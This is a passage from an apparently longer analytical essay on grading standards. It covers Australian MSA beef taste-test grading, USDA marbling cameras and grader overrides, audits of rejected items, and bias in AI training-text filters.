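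Most of these criticisms were forecasts. According to the hearing transcript on openparliament.ca, inspectors could still tell the classes apart by eye in the first year because no look-alike varieties had yet been registered. So neither the mix-ups nor the better yields had had time to appear. Fowler later reported that recent general purpose varieties yielded 10% to 15% more, and that declarations had revealed farmers who weren't sure which variety they were growing and elevators that weren't sure what was in their bins. Fowler had campaigned against KVD and was not a neutral witness, but that confusion must have begun before the rule ended.

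### Building beef grades from taste tests

The Australian beef industry built a grading system, Meat Standards Australia (MSA), from results. It predicts how much ordinary people will enjoy a particular piece of beef cooked in a particular way. *Current usage and future development of the Meat Standards Australia (MSA) grading* (Polkinghorne, Watson and colleagues, 2008) describes a version that covered 40 muscles and up to six cooking methods. In practice, each carcass received 137 grades, while an American carcass gets one quality grade. A cheap shoulder cut can therefore earn as many stars as an expensive steak.

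The tasters are untrained. A trained panel gives steadier scores, but Watson, Gee and colleagues (2008) point out in *Consumer assessment of eating quality* that training may also shift the average away from what ordinary people would say. Suppose scores for a steak have a standard deviation of 10 points among trained tasters and 20 among ordinary people. The average of ten scores then has a standard error of about 3 points for the trained panel and 6 for the public. But if training has made the panel 8 points harsher, adding more trained tasters won't correct that error, while adding more ordinary tasters would bring the public's average closer to the right answer.

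Each taster eats seven samples. Everyone starts with the same middling steak, so that an unusually good or bad first sample doesn't affect how they judge the rest. The other six vary widely in quality and are ordered so that each product appears equally often in each position and equally often after each of the others. Ten people taste each cut. Using 40 would halve the standard error but cost about four times as much.

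Tasters score each sample from 0 to 100 on four scales. McGilchrist and Sarker (2025), in *Comparison of USDA and MSA Graded Beef*, give the weights:

score = 0.3 × tenderness + 0.1 × juiciness + 0.3 × flavour + 0.3 × overall liking

A steak rated 70 for tenderness, 60 for juiciness, 65 for flavour and 68 for overall liking gets a combined score of 66.9. Tasters also tick a box to rate the sample as unsatisfactory, good everyday, better than everyday or premium. MSA sets the boundaries between grades by comparing these choices with the scores.

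| Score | Grade |
|---|---|
| Below 46 | Ungraded |
| 46–63 | 3 stars, good everyday |
| 64–75 | 4 stars, better than everyday |
| 76 or more | 5 stars, premium |

Nobody can taste a steak and then sell it, so a statistical model predicts the score from facts that a plant can record. These include marbling, the carcass's weight and acidity, signs of the animal's age, how the plant hung the carcass, and how long the meat will age. The 2008 model was based on more than 32,000 cuts and 53,000 tasters. The industry website Good Meat's *World leading eating quality grading program* now lists over 1.7 million taste tests of beef and sheepmeat in 13 countries. Polkinghorne and colleagues report that the model's average error was less than one point for most combinations of cut and cooking method. That is an average over many pieces, so an individual steak can still disappoint.

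Marbling, the main basis of the American quality grade, explains only about 15% of the variation in consumers' scores, according to McGilchrist and Sarker. They served 144 American and Australian cuts to 240 people in Japan. Beef graded 5-star by Meat Standards Australia (MSA) scored highest. Prime, the top USDA grade, matched MSA's 4-star, and Choice matched its 3-star. Meat & Livestock Australia runs MSA and published the study, whose stated purpose was to demonstrate MSA's advantage. The cuts also came from different cattle and plants, so the study compared the two countries' beef as well as their grading systems.

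### Judging a text filter by the model it feeds

AI developers can judge a filter for training text by training a model on what it keeps. To compare two filters, a developer runs both on the same collection of web pages, trains two models of the same size on equal amounts of text, one from each filter, and gives both models the same tests. If one model does clearly better, its filter was more useful for that purpose, whatever anyone thinks of the pages it kept.

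Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, made many comparisons of this kind with models that are now old. They also had people label web pages for quality and measured how well each filter agreed with the labels. Filters that agreed more closely with the labels did not tend to produce better models. The researchers chose a small classifier that selected pages resembling answers to instructions and posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. It produced a better model than the filter that agreed best with people.

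This result is a problem for the trained-grader view, at least for training text. People can tell whether a page is well written, but they have little experience of what a model learns from it. A clumsy forum post with a useful explanation may teach a model more than an elegant essay that repeats what thousands of other pages contain.

The trained model's score depends on the tests, though. If they consist mostly of exam questions, filters that keep textbook-like pages will tend to do best, and a developer who wants a model that writes natural dialogue might need a different filter. The best filter for a small model may also be too strict for a large one, which needs more text. And because a single score covers millions of pages, it can't show whether the filter was right to reject any one of them, or whose writing it tends to reject.

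### Whose results count

People can agree on a prediction and still disagree about the grade. *Beef quality grades as determined by Korean and Australian consumers* found that MSA's model predicted both groups' scores well for most of the beef tested, but that the Koreans set the boundaries for the lower grades about 4 to 10 points higher. If the Australian boundary for an acceptable steak is 46, the Korean one would be between 50 and 56. A steak scoring 48 would then be good everyday beef to the Australians and unsatisfactory to the Koreans. Meat & Livestock Australia's *International collaboration* nevertheless describes its grade thresholds as "internationally consistent".

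The choice of tasters matters too. MSA recruited regular beef eaters aged 20 to 50 who liked their meat cooked medium, so its grades may be less useful to someone who likes steak well done. Tastes also change, and Polkinghorne and colleagues accept that the model must change with them.

The same difficulty arose among buyers of Canadian wheat. To join the winter wheat class, a new variety had to match reference varieties in milling tests, which do measure results. But Fowler found that a winter wheat rated "poor" for flour yield gave 1.8% more flour than a Red Spring wheat rated "excellent". Canadian millers kept buying several winter wheats that the Wheat Board considered inferior and priced lower. The Commission still decided to move those varieties to the general purpose class, whose wheat was restricted to feed and fuel. The Board relied on results from its premium export markets and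 the millers on results from their own flour, so both could claim to judge wheat by its results.

Defenders of the results view can answer that an organisation has to choose its customers anyway, and that under this view it at least has to say who they are. An exporter could use the same taste tests with different cut-offs for Korea and Australia. That works when the customers are known in advance, but a general-purpose filter for training text serves people with many different purposes.

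### Grading before the results are in

Hardly anyone can grade individual items by their results. A farmer at a grain elevator needs an answer within minutes, but the crop may not be baked into bread for months. Getting results can also take a lot of compute, since each filter comparison requires training at least one new model.

The usual answer is to use results to choose a rule and then grade by the rule, as MSA does. This meets much of the complaint that sellers have nothing to check at the time of sale. Cattle farmers can't predict what strangers will think of a steak, but they can find out that older animals and meat with a high pH (too little acidity) get lower grades. The organisation still has to publish the rule in a form that suppliers can use. A model that combines many measurements is harder to check than a limit on a cucumber's length, though a calculator that shows the predicted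 grade would help.

A rule chosen this way can stop predicting well as the goods change. KVD began as a quick way to recognise good bread wheat, and it shaped breeding so strongly that few exceptions could arise. To find out whether such a rule still works, an organisation has to test some of the items the rule excludes. Canadian officials instead refused to test the quality of the three disease-resistant lines.

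Even a rule that predicts well can treat individual suppliers unfairly. MSA's model lowers the predicted score of beef from cattle with tropical ancestry because such beef is tougher on average. A farmer whose tropical cattle happen to produce tender beef loses money because of that average. This may be acceptable for beef if it keeps the grading system workable. But suppose St George's had found that students from certain backgrounds did slightly worse in exams. Marking down every applicant from those backgrounds might have improved its predictions a little, but it would still have been discrimination. An organisation can use results to find which features predict success, but it also needs a rule about which of those features it may use.

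## Which should change when a camera and beef graders disagree

In 2006 USDA approved two cameras for scoring marbling, but it did not use them officially for another three years because they gave lower grades than its own graders. USDA then adjusted the cameras' grades to match the graders rather than retraining the graders to match the cameras, and some people in the beef trade saw this as lowering the standard.

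To grade a carcass, a plant worker cuts it between the 12th and 13th ribs, and the camera photographs the exposed ribeye. Software then scores the marbling, with 100 points for each degree. The grades for young cattle begin at these scores.

| Grade | Least marbling allowed | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Select | Slight | 300 |
| Choice | Small | 400 |
| Prime | Slightly abundant | 700 |

A USDA grader still has to check the animal's maturity, the colour of the meat and other things the camera can't assess.

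USDA began looking for such a machine after the 1978 audit of its graders. According to *History of Instrument Assessment of Beef* (Woerner and Belk, 2017), USDA enlisted NASA in 1979, and Kansas State University won a contract to build the first prototype in 1980. In 1984 the industry switched its efforts to ultrasound, hoping to grade carcasses before they were chilled or cut. Ultrasound made little progress, and cameras didn't become the priority again until 1994.

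### Two groups of graders

USDA approved the cameras because they agreed with its expert graders. *Establishing an appropriate mode of comparison for measuring the performance* (Moore, Bass and colleagues, 2010) describes how the researchers developed the test of agreement. Three experts independently scored 1,068 carcasses in one trial and 1,242 in another. On 95% of the carcasses, the experts' scores were within 96 points of each other, nearly a whole degree of marbling. The researchers also extracted and weighed the fat from 257 samples, but the results were not a suitable check on the experts' scores, so they had no laboratory measure that could replace the panel.

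The camera scored carcasses far more consistently than the experts did. When staff placed it on the same carcass three times, its scores were almost identical.

After the approval, USDA compared the cameras with its field graders, who grade carcasses as they move along the line. Beef Research, a beef industry website, reports that the cameras gave lower marbling scores than the field graders, by enough to stop packers from adopting the cameras. Since the cameras matched the experts, the field graders must have been more generous than the experts, which means USDA had been using two different standards for the same scores.

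### How USDA moved the lines

According to a 2013 audit by the USDA Office of Inspector General, a panel of experts graded thousands of images in 2006, and USDA used their grades to set the cameras' first cut-offs at 295, 395 and 695. These are five points below the round numbers, probably because experts score to the nearest ten. The industry objected that the cameras' grades did not match those of human graders. It analysed its own data with the camera makers and proposed lower cut-offs.

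USDA then asked experts to grade the images from the industry's study. But the experts saw the camera's score before giving their own, which the Inspector General thought could have biased them. In the end USDA chose lines that were similar to the results of all three studies but didn't exactly match any of them.

| Grade | First camera line | Adopted line | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select | 295 | 283 | −12 |
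| Choice | 395 | 381 | −14 |
| Prime | 695 | 638 | −57 |

A carcass that the camera scored at 650 would have been Choice under the first grade cutoffs but became Prime under the adopted ones. According to Beef Research, USDA chose the final cutoffs only after comparing grades on more than 400,000 carcasses.

The Ag Information Network's *Official instrument grading for beef coming soon* (2008) reported that in November 2008 the head of USDA's meat grading branch expected to approve the final standard at an industry meeting the next month. Official use began on 1 September 2009, according to USDA's *New technology means increased consistency and efficiency grading beef* (2011). By 2011, ten plants were using cameras to help grade about 40% of the carcasses that USDA graded each day.

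### A lower standard or the same one

Critics called the change a reduction in American beef standards, and they had some good arguments. The experts had more time than the field graders and had qualified the cameras. USDA lowered the lines after objections from an industry that earns more when carcasses get higher grades. Packers also choose whether to use cameras, so USDA could not easily insist on grades they disliked. The 1978 audit had found that most grading errors favoured the packers. If field graders were still too lenient, matching the cameras to them would make their leniency permanent.

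One defense of USDA's change to the cutoffs is that a camera's score doesn't correspond to a grade until someone matches the two. If field graders had long been giving Choice to carcasses that the camera would score at 385, then shoppers had been buying that beef as Choice for years. Under the original cutoffs, a plant with a camera would have graded such a carcass Select, while a plant without one would have graded it Choice. On this view, USDA left the grades unchanged and corrected the new instrument to match them.

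That reply works better for Choice than for Prime. The 14-point difference for Choice is small compared with the disagreements among experts. The 57-point difference for Prime is more than half a degree, so the field graders' idea of Prime clearly differed from the experts'. Matching the field graders avoided a sudden change in the market, but it did not explain why they disagreed with the experts.

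### Where the $375 million came from

The Inspector General warned that consumers might be overpaying by more than $375 million a year. The warning applied only if the first lines were more accurate than the adopted ones, which the audit did not establish.

According to a footnote, the figure comes from a 2008 USDA report, which multiplied a loss of $14.33 per carcass by the 26.2 million carcasses graded in 2006 to get about $375 million. But the 2008 report presented this as the loss if USDA did *not* change the camera standard. The Inspector General used an estimate of what the stricter lines would cost, presumably to the industry, as an estimate of what the looser lines might cost consumers.

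The two amounts would be equal only if prices were the same under either set of lines. With stricter lines, less beef would qualify as Choice or Prime, and the price of that beef would probably rise. The $375 million also covers every carcass USDA graded, although cameras were helping to grade only about 40% of them and human graders were deciding the rest much as they had before. So the figure gives an idea of how much money depends on small changes in the lines, but it doesn't measure harm to shoppers.

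### Could anyone taste the difference?

To address the complaint about lower standards, researchers compared the camera grades with how the beef tasted. According to Beef Research, they selected 718 carcasses from plants in Colorado, Kansas, Nebraska and Texas, using camera scores to cover seven degrees of marbling. They aged strip loin steaks from both sides of each carcass for 14 days. A machine measured the force needed to cut one steak, and a trained panel tasted the other and rated its juiciness, tenderness and flavours from 0 to 15. The panel also rated the overall experience, which the researchers counted as positive at 7.5 or more.

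| Marbling | Usual grade for young cattle | Steaks with a positive rating |
|---|---|---|
| Traces | Below Select | 15% |
| Slight | Select | 29% |
| Small | Choice | 62% |
| Modest or moderate | Choice | 80–90% |
| Slightly or moderately abundant | Prime | 98–99% |

The biggest improvement was between slight and small marbling, where Select ends and Choice begins. The range within Choice was also wide. Shoppers whose steak had small marbling were much more likely to be disappointed than those whose steak had modest or moderate marbling, though both paid for the same grade.

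Marbling explained 61% of the variation in the overall ratings, far more than the figure of about 15% that McGilchrist and Sarker give for consumers, but the two figures aren't really comparable. This study used one cut and trained tasters. It also deliberately included very lean and very marbled carcasses, which makes marbling look more important than it would in an ordinary day's production.

The researchers then sorted the carcasses into grades using both the first camera lines and the adopted ones. Both methods separated better beef from worse, with little noticeable difference between them. This is good evidence that the change did not ruin the grades, but weaker evidence that the carcasses whose grade changed deserved the higher one, because adding worse carcasses to a grade may barely lower its average. Suppose 98% of 100 Prime steaks are good, and USDA adds 30 steaks of which only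 85% are good. The share of good steaks in the whole group falls only to 95%, although the added steaks are much more likely to disappoint.

The disputed Prime carcasses, with scores from 638 to 694, had moderate marbling on the original scale. If their eating quality matched that of other beef with moderate marbling, 10% to 20% of them were unsatisfying, compared with 1% or 2% of carcasses with slightly abundant marbling. The disputed Choice carcasses were probably much closer in eating quality to those just above the old line. If eating quality rises steadily from the middle of "slight" to the middle of "small", about 42% of steaks with a marbling score of 388 would be good, compared with 46% at 402.

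### What happened in the plants

The 2013 audit also found problems with how plants used the cameras. USDA allowed graders to override the camera's marbling score with their own judgment only if they thought the score was wrong by at least 100 points. If the camera's score was 420 and the grader thought it should be 340, the carcass stayed Choice, even though the grader was sure it was Select. Many graders told the USDA Office of Inspector General that this rule frustrated them.

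Plants could also ask for another grade. Under traditional grading, up to six graders might look at the same carcass, and USDA officials said the plant always kept the highest result. This makes high grades more likely even when every grader is honest. Suppose a carcass deserves a score of 680, and graders' scores for it vary with a standard deviation of 35 points. One grader has about a 28% chance of calling it Prime. If six grade it independently, there is about an 87% chance that at least one calls it Prime. Plants also photographed carcasses repeatedly to get higher grades, until USDA limited them to three new images.

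Some plants used the camera to decide whether a carcass was Choice, then switched to a human grader to decide whether it qualified for Certified Angus Beef, a premium brand that requires a marbling score of at least 500. One official estimated that this increased the number of qualifying carcasses by 2% to 3%. The Inspector General recommended that independent experts consider whether to allow this switching.

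One camera scored 20 points too high for several months. Staff tested it against a reference every morning, but 20 points was within the permitted tolerance, so nobody corrected it. The error was larger than the 14-point change to the Choice line that USDA and the industry had debated at length.

A 20-point error in marbling scores can change the grade of many carcasses because many are close to a grade cutoff. Yates (2015), in *Examining the Impact of a Beef Marbling Tolerance of 40*, cites a 2011 national survey in which marbling scores averaged 440 with a standard deviation of 98. If the scores followed a bell curve, about 7% of carcasses would have been less than 20 points short of Choice. At a plant that handled 5,000 cattle a day, a camera that scored 20 points too high would have raised about 350 of them from Select to Choice.

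A daily tolerance suits random errors, which tend to cancel out, but errors in the same direction every day add up. USDA could have caught such a pattern by also setting a much tighter limit on the camera's average error over a month. The agency had no camera of its own to carry from plant to plant for comparison, and the Inspector General told it to consider buying one.

The American Meat Science Association responded in 2014 with a review, which concluded, according to Provisioner's *Review of Instrument Augmented Assessment of USDA Beef Carcass Quality Grades Paper* (2014), that cameras were much more consistent than people and sorted carcasses effectively by expected eating quality. The Inspector General had asked for independent experts, but John Scanga, one of the review's editors, had worked on the study by Moore and colleagues that led to one camera's approval. Consistency was never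 the main dispute, because a camera can apply a grade line consistently wherever USDA puts it.

### How often graders overrode the cameras

In spring 2015, USDA tested a lower override threshold of 40 points at four plants. Staff from the branch responsible for grading standards, rather than ordinary line graders, scored the carcasses. They overrode the camera on 5.3% of 7,685 carcasses. Yates reports that about 93% of the overrides lowered the score, and that nearly all of them changed the grade. At the time's prices, the overrides would have reduced the value of 1,000 carcasses by about $4,700.

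So the experts in 2015 thought the cameras were too generous, just as the experts in 2006 had been stricter than the field graders. We would expect this if USDA had built the field graders' leniency into the cameras. But Meat+Poultry's *Meat perspectives beef instrument grading* describes a national audit in which marbling scores from USDA grading supervisors and from cameras were virtually identical.

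When the experts overrode the camera, they usually chose a score ending in 60, 70 or 80, and almost never one ending in 90. If the camera scored a carcass at 430 and an expert thought it was 390, the expert was allowed to lower it to Select. Yates expected many such cases but found hardly any. The experts may have been giving the benefit of the doubt to carcasses that just missed a grade, although no rule told them to.

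USDA then adopted the 40-point threshold and had graders at ten plants record their overrides for six months. *Post Implementation Override Study* (Yates and Horne, 2016) found that the graders changed the grades of only about 41,000 of 4,364,011 carcasses (0.94%). They again lowered grades more often than they raised them, at 0.77% of carcasses versus 0.17%.

The rate fell from 1.63% in the first week to 0.81% in the last. Yates and Horne attribute this to the Hawthorne effect, in which people change their behaviour because they know someone is watching. The graders knew USDA was counting their overrides, so they may have checked more carefully at first and then returned to their usual habits.

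This is plausible, but the figures would look much the same if graders had come to trust the camera or had grown tired of disputing its grades. The figures also don't show which rate is the better estimate of how often the camera was wrong. It may be the higher one, if the graders were more careful in the first week. To find out, someone would have had to regrade a sample of the carcasses from each period.

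The low rate is also poor evidence that the cameras were accurate. In the pilot, experts whose only job was to check the scores changed about 5% of grades. If they were right and the cattle were similar, line graders were correcting only about one in five of the camera's errors. Line graders had other things to check and less time. They could also see the camera's score, which might have influenced their own.

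Override rates differed between plants. At one plant, graders raised a grade only once in six months. At plants with one shift, graders lowered Prime to Choice on 0.64% of carcasses, while at plants with two shifts they did so on 0.02% during the day and 0.04% at night. The cameras' daily test readings were almost unrelated to the number of overrides, so they can't explain these differences. Differences in the cattle or in the people grading them might.

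### The 2017 update

A new version of a beef-grading camera came into use in February 2017 and soon reached nine plants that handled half of America's grain-fed cattle, according to Nemetz's *USDA Says Graders Can Override Camera Errors*. Graders noticed that the camera was not working as expected and began to override it more often than usual.

USDA adjusted the camera in late October. Rumours spread that it had been grading too many carcasses too high, and a cattle broker argued that packers now had to bid more for cattle that would grade well. In WLJ's *Changes come to grading cameras* (2017), Greg Ibach, a USDA under secretary, called the effects minor. The new camera's software changed again in November, and USDA lowered the override threshold from 40 points to 20 at every plant with cameras.

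The overrides had signaled a problem, but slowly, because many of the cameras had been running since the summer. But graders can also change in ways that affect overrides, so USDA needs another check to tell whether they or the cameras have changed.

USDA had also changed its benchmark for the cameras again, from experts to field graders, and now to an earlier camera. Ibach said the first adjustment brought the new camera into line with the old one. Each step was reasonable, but small errors can accumulate when each instrument is adjusted to match the one before.

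Lowering the override threshold helps graders correct the camera's errors but also lets them introduce more of their own. The spread among Moore and colleagues' experts suggests that one expert's scores have a standard deviation of roughly 30 points. Suppose the camera scores two carcasses at 410, but the correct scores are 410 for the first and 370 for the second. If a grader judges both without being influenced by the camera, the chance of an override is as follows.

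| Override threshold | Wrongly lowers the first carcass | Correctly lowers the second carcass |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | Less than 0.1% | 2% |
| 40 points | 9% | 50% |
| 20 points | 25% | 75% |

With a threshold of 100 points, the grader can overturn almost none of the camera's scores. Lowering it to 20 lets the grader catch most of the bad scores, but the grader also overturns a quarter of the good ones. The best threshold depends on how often the camera is wrong, which can't be worked out from override counts alone.

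### Newer cameras and plant employees

Under the USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *Data Requirements* (2024), plants must send USDA a record of every carcass graded with a camera, including which camera, operator and grader were involved. Each time a grader overrides the camera, they must also send the size of the disagreement and the camera's images of the ribeye. The totals USDA previously analysed were not detailed enough to show why problems occurred. It can now check whether one grader overrides far more often than others who use the same camera.

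There are also more kinds of camera to keep in agreement. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service added three on 22 August 2025, bringing the total to five (*USDA Announces Approved Instruments for Beef Grading*, 2025). One of the new ones uses a Google Pixel 7a phone.

In some plants, the packer's own employees now apply the grades. USDA must certify these employees, and they override the camera when they disagree with it by at least 40 points and the override would change the grade. The USDA Agricultural Marketing Service's *USDA Beef Carcass Grading Instrument Enhanced Grading (IEG) Program* (2026) contains the current rules, in effect since 26 May 2026. Perishable News' *USDA Updates the Procedures for Instrument Enhanced Grading for Beef Carcasses* (2020) reported an early version.

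A USDA grader then checks a sample. If a plant handles more than 2,200 cattle in a shift, the normal sample is 200 carcasses, and the plant passes with up to 11 defects. By the binomial formula, a plant with a 5% defect rate would pass about 70% of the time, and one with an 8% rate about 12% of the time. A plant that fails gets stricter checks, and if it fails those too, USDA graders take over for a week.

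The definition of a defect is generous. If an employee grades a carcass Choice and the USDA grader scores it at 360, that is not a defect, even though the written minimum is 400. A score of 350 counts as half a defect, and 330 as a whole one. Some tolerance is necessary, since a single grader can easily be off by 30 points. But a plant could grade nearly every carcass between 360 and 400 as Choice and still record few defects. USDA could detect this by checking whether a plant's small errors mostly favour the plant.

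### The argument in 2026

USDA still promotes the cameras mainly for efficiency and consistency. In KXEL's *Greater consistency and quality for consumers and retailers* (July 2026), a USDA official described artificial intelligence as a way to save time and money in meat grading.

In *Nothing Farcical About Camera Grading*, the consultant Nevil Speer responds to a commentator who had called camera grading "the biggest farce in the industry". The commentator complained that packers and cattle feeders love the cameras while consumers don't know they are getting less than they paid for. Speer replies that grades did not jump when the cameras arrived, and that the weekly shares of Prime beef in Nebraska, Kansas and Texas have moved together more closely since then.

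The second point is good evidence that the cameras made grading more consistent, since seasonal changes should affect all three states. The first point is not evidence against the critic's claim, because USDA had set the lines to match the field graders. Grades should have stayed about the same whether those graders were right or too lenient.

The share of carcasses graded Prime roughly doubled, from 6.2% in 2017 to 12.2% in 2025 (Wallace, 2026, *USDA reviews beef grades, rescinds Biden-era rules*). USDA credits better genetics, feeding and husbandry. The 2009 change to the lines came too early to explain the rise, but a gradual upward drift in the cameras would produce the same kind of increase.

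USDA is reviewing the written standard. The American Wagyu Association, whose breed is known for heavy marbling, asked USDA to consider dividing Prime into levels. USDA is also asking whether to drop some of the maturity requirements for young cattle. A retired USDA grader who commented on Wallace's article objected that a breed's poor fit with the grades was no reason to change them. Brown (2026), in *Modern beef grading should reward true value*, wants grading to give more reward for lean meat and efficient production as well as marbling. Martin (2026) reports in *Beef Industry Gets More Time to Respond* that USDA extended the comment deadline to 7 December 2026.

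### What each view would have advised

People who think trained graders set the standard must choose between two groups of them. If the authority is the best graders working in good conditions, as defenders of this view argued about the 1978 audit, then USDA should have kept the first lines and retrained its field graders, perhaps phasing in the change to avoid a sudden shortage of Choice and Prime beef. If the authority is the people who grade beef every day, USDA was right to move the lines. Field graders have daily experience, but they work under time pressure in plants that benefit from high grades.

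On the written-specification view, USDA should have gone back to the official descriptions and photographs of each degree of marbling. If field graders were giving Prime to beef with only moderate marbling, they were wrong, even if everyone in the trade was used to it. If USDA thought the written minimum was too strict, it should have proposed a new one and invited comments. The Inspector General similarly recommended that USDA publish the evidence behind its camera standards for review. The photographs cannot settle every case, though, since even USDA's experts differed by more than 96 points on about one carcass in 20.

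According to the results view, USDA should have had people taste the disputed beef before choosing the lines. USDA's *United States Standards for Grades of Carcass Beef* (2014) says the quality grades are meant to identify differences in eating satisfaction, so this view is arguably USDA's own. The study of 718 carcasses suggests that the Choice line made little difference to diners and that the Prime line deserved more attention. It also suggests that USDA might help shoppers more by splitting Choice into two grades than by moving either line.

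### What evidence would settle it

USDA could learn why its experts and field graders disagreed by having both groups score the same carcasses without seeing the camera's score or each other's. Each group should score them twice, once at line speed and once with plenty of time and good light. If the field graders became as strict as the experts when they had time and good light, working conditions caused the disagreement, and the cameras should not have copied the field graders' usual grades. If the field graders were still more generous, the two groups had learned different standards, and USDA would have had to choose one.

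For the taste question, researchers should compare the disputed carcasses with those just above the old lines, rather than compare whole grades. If 85% of the disputed Prime steaks and 98% of the undisputed ones are good, about 70 steaks from each group would usually be enough to detect the difference. For the disputed Choice steaks, distinguishing 42% from 46% would take about 2,400 from each group. Such a small difference in taste hardly matters to one diner, though the price difference still matters to the farmer.

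Eating quality improves gradually as marbling increases, so taste tests cannot fully determine where Choice should begin. USDA has to decide how many disappointing steaks a grade may include. It could then test every new version of the software on a fixed set of ribeye images with agreed scores before a plant uses it. To check the lenses and lighting as well, USDA would need to carry a reference camera from plant to plant and photograph the same carcasses with it and the plant's own camera.

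## Checking the items that were rejected

Most filters discard the items they reject, so nobody counts the false rejections and audits of these filters are prone to verification bias. USDA can regrade a beef carcass, by contrast, because the carcass stays on the rail whatever grade it receives.

Suppose a filter examines 10,000 items and the company later learns how every accepted item turned out.

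| | Good | Bad | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Accepted** | 7,600 | 400 | 8,000 |
| **Rejected** | Unknown | Unknown | 2,000 |

The company knows that 95% of the accepted items were good. If all 2,000 rejected items were bad, the filter made no false rejections. If they were all good, it rejected 2,000 of 9,600 good items, or 21%. The company's records fit both cases equally well. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate such limits for any partly checked collection. Checking the 8,000 accepted items again, however carefully, can't narrow these limits.

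### Four ways to check rejections

The simplest remedy is to review a random sample of the rejected items. This takes reviewers' time, and the company has to keep what it rejects, which is easy with essays but hard with perishable goods such as lettuces.

Suppose reviewers check 300 rejections and find none that were wrong. If 1% of all rejections were wrong, a sample of 300 would contain no wrong ones only 4.9% of the time (0.99^300). So the company can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1% of its rejections are wrong. When reviewers find no wrong rejections, dividing 3 by the number they checked gives approximately this limit, so a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 reviews. A single wrong rejection among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

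This 1% is a share of the rejected items, but a false rejection rate is a share of the good items. In the example above, 1% of the rejected items is 20 items, or about 0.3% of the good items.

The calculation assumes that the company chose the sample at random and fixed its size in advance. The limit no longer holds if the auditor finds an error at the 40th review and keeps drawing fresh samples until 300 reviews in a row are clean. The limit also applies only to rejections as a whole, and errors may be concentrated in one kind of item. If 2% of the rejections are in an unusual format, a sample of 300 will include about six of them, and six clean reviews are consistent with an error rate as high as 39% for that format. An auditor who suspects a particular kind of item should sample it separately.

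Reviewers may also share the grader's unstated standard and approve its wrong rejections. An organisation can avoid this by letting some rejected items through to see how they turn out. A lender, for instance, could approve a random 1% of the applicants it would normally refuse and see who repays. It would lose money on the bad loans, but it could reduce the losses by approving borderline applicants more often than weaker ones, as long as it weights the results. If borderline applicants have a 10% chance of approval and the others 1%, each borderline loan should count as 10 and each of the others as 100. A drug company can't use this method on rejected injections because releasing them could harm patients.

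Auditors can also plant items known to be good among the ordinary ones and count how many of the planted items the grader rejects. Canadian wheat breeders did this when they hid registered varieties in their trials. This method measures the false rejection rate directly, but someone has to find items whose quality nobody disputes, including unusual ones.

Two graders can assess the same items without access to each other's verdicts, and staff can then review the items on which they disagree. This requires a second round of grading and misses any good item that both graders reject. If each grader wrongly rejects 100 of 1,000 good items at random, the review will miss only the 10 or so that both reject, but if both follow the same unstated rule, they will reject the same 100 and the review will miss them all.

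### Whose writing text filters reject

Text filters are easier to check than most graders because the rejected web pages are often still online. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, a 2022 study, rebuilt GPT-3's filter and used it to score 910,000 articles from 1,410 school newspapers. Social advantages each had a small effect. After adjustment for other factors, doubling local home values raised a newspaper's average score by about 1 percentage point, as did having 17 percentage points more college graduates in the area. Topic had a much larger effect, with opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scoring about 35 points higher than pieces about food. Using words like "I" or "you" lowered the score by about 5 points.

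The study also ran the filter on texts that other people had already judged, which is similar to planting items known to be good. Articles from unreliable news sites scored as well as those from reliable ones. The topic of an English-proficiency essay predicted its score far better than the examiners' mark did. Plays and poetry that had won a Pulitzer Prize scored lower than fan fiction. So the filter was not measuring accuracy or literary merit, though the social factors together explained only 14% of the variation among schools.

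In *Data Caricatures* (2025), Deas, Vente and colleagues tested 16 filters on web pages in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules, and in White Mainstream English. Thirteen of the filters were more likely to remove the pages in African American Language. But the researchers had found those pages with a classifier built from tweets. When native speakers checked pages the classifier had picked from another collection, they found features of the language in only 23% to 45% of them, depending on the classifier's confidence. Many of the rest were lists of search terms or musicians' names, so some of the filters' low scores may have been correct.

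A filter can also discard a lot of content without removing what its makers most want to avoid. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) found that filters favouring pages similar to a high-quality collection removed 11.2% to 44.6% of the content, compared with 1% to 4.2% for a list of sexual words. The quality filters still kept most of the toxic content.

In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) had two linguistics students review 500 sentences. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content that four filters had flagged for removal. That figure can't be read as the share of the filters' ordinary rejections that are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which automated systems disagreed, and the students often disagreed with each other (kappa was 0.46). The study also doesn't show that the sentences would improve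 a language model, which is what matters on the results view.

The same audit compared how often the filters flagged sentences mentioning different groups. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, the list of sexual words caught 77% of those mentioning transgender people and 49% of those mentioning cisgender people. Some of this gap may come from the subjects of the pages, since pornography sites also use terms for these groups. Measuring how much would require comparing sentences about the same subject that differ only in whom they mention.

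### Appeals against grain grades

People rarely find out that a filter has discarded their web pages. When people do learn of a rejection, they can appeal, and each appeal gives the organisation a rejected item to check when someone cares about the answer.

The Federal Grain Inspection Service's *Review Inspections of Grains and Commodities* (2015) describes three levels of review for a lot of grain inspected in the United States. An owner or buyer who disputes a grade can ask the agency that gave it for a reinspection. They can also ask the Service's field office for an appeal inspection, with or without a reinspection first. After that, they can go to the Board of Appeals and Review, whose decision is final.

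To make the second opinion more independent, the original inspector normally may not take part, and reviewers should use different equipment if they have it. The owner has until the end of the second business day to ask for a review, and must normally do so before the grain leaves. Inspectors keep a sample of the grain on file, so the Board can grade the same kernels as the inspectors below it. Vegetable growers who supply a supermarket have no such sample once a rejected load has spoiled.

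The system also limits attempts to shop for a better grade. An appeal can review any grade factor from the original inspection, and its result replaces the original, so a seller who appeals risks a lower grade. Buyers can appeal too, so the reviews can catch false acceptances as well as false rejections. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Who may request appeal inspection services* allows only one appeal per inspection and one Board appeal per appeal. Beef plants, by contrast, could have several graders look at a carcass and keep the highest grade.

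Inspectors grade a ship's cargo in portions during loading. When a portion's result is disputed, they average the review result with the earlier one, unless the two differ by more than a set tolerance, in which case the new result replaces the old. This makes sense if small differences are mostly random.

### Rescored essays in Texas

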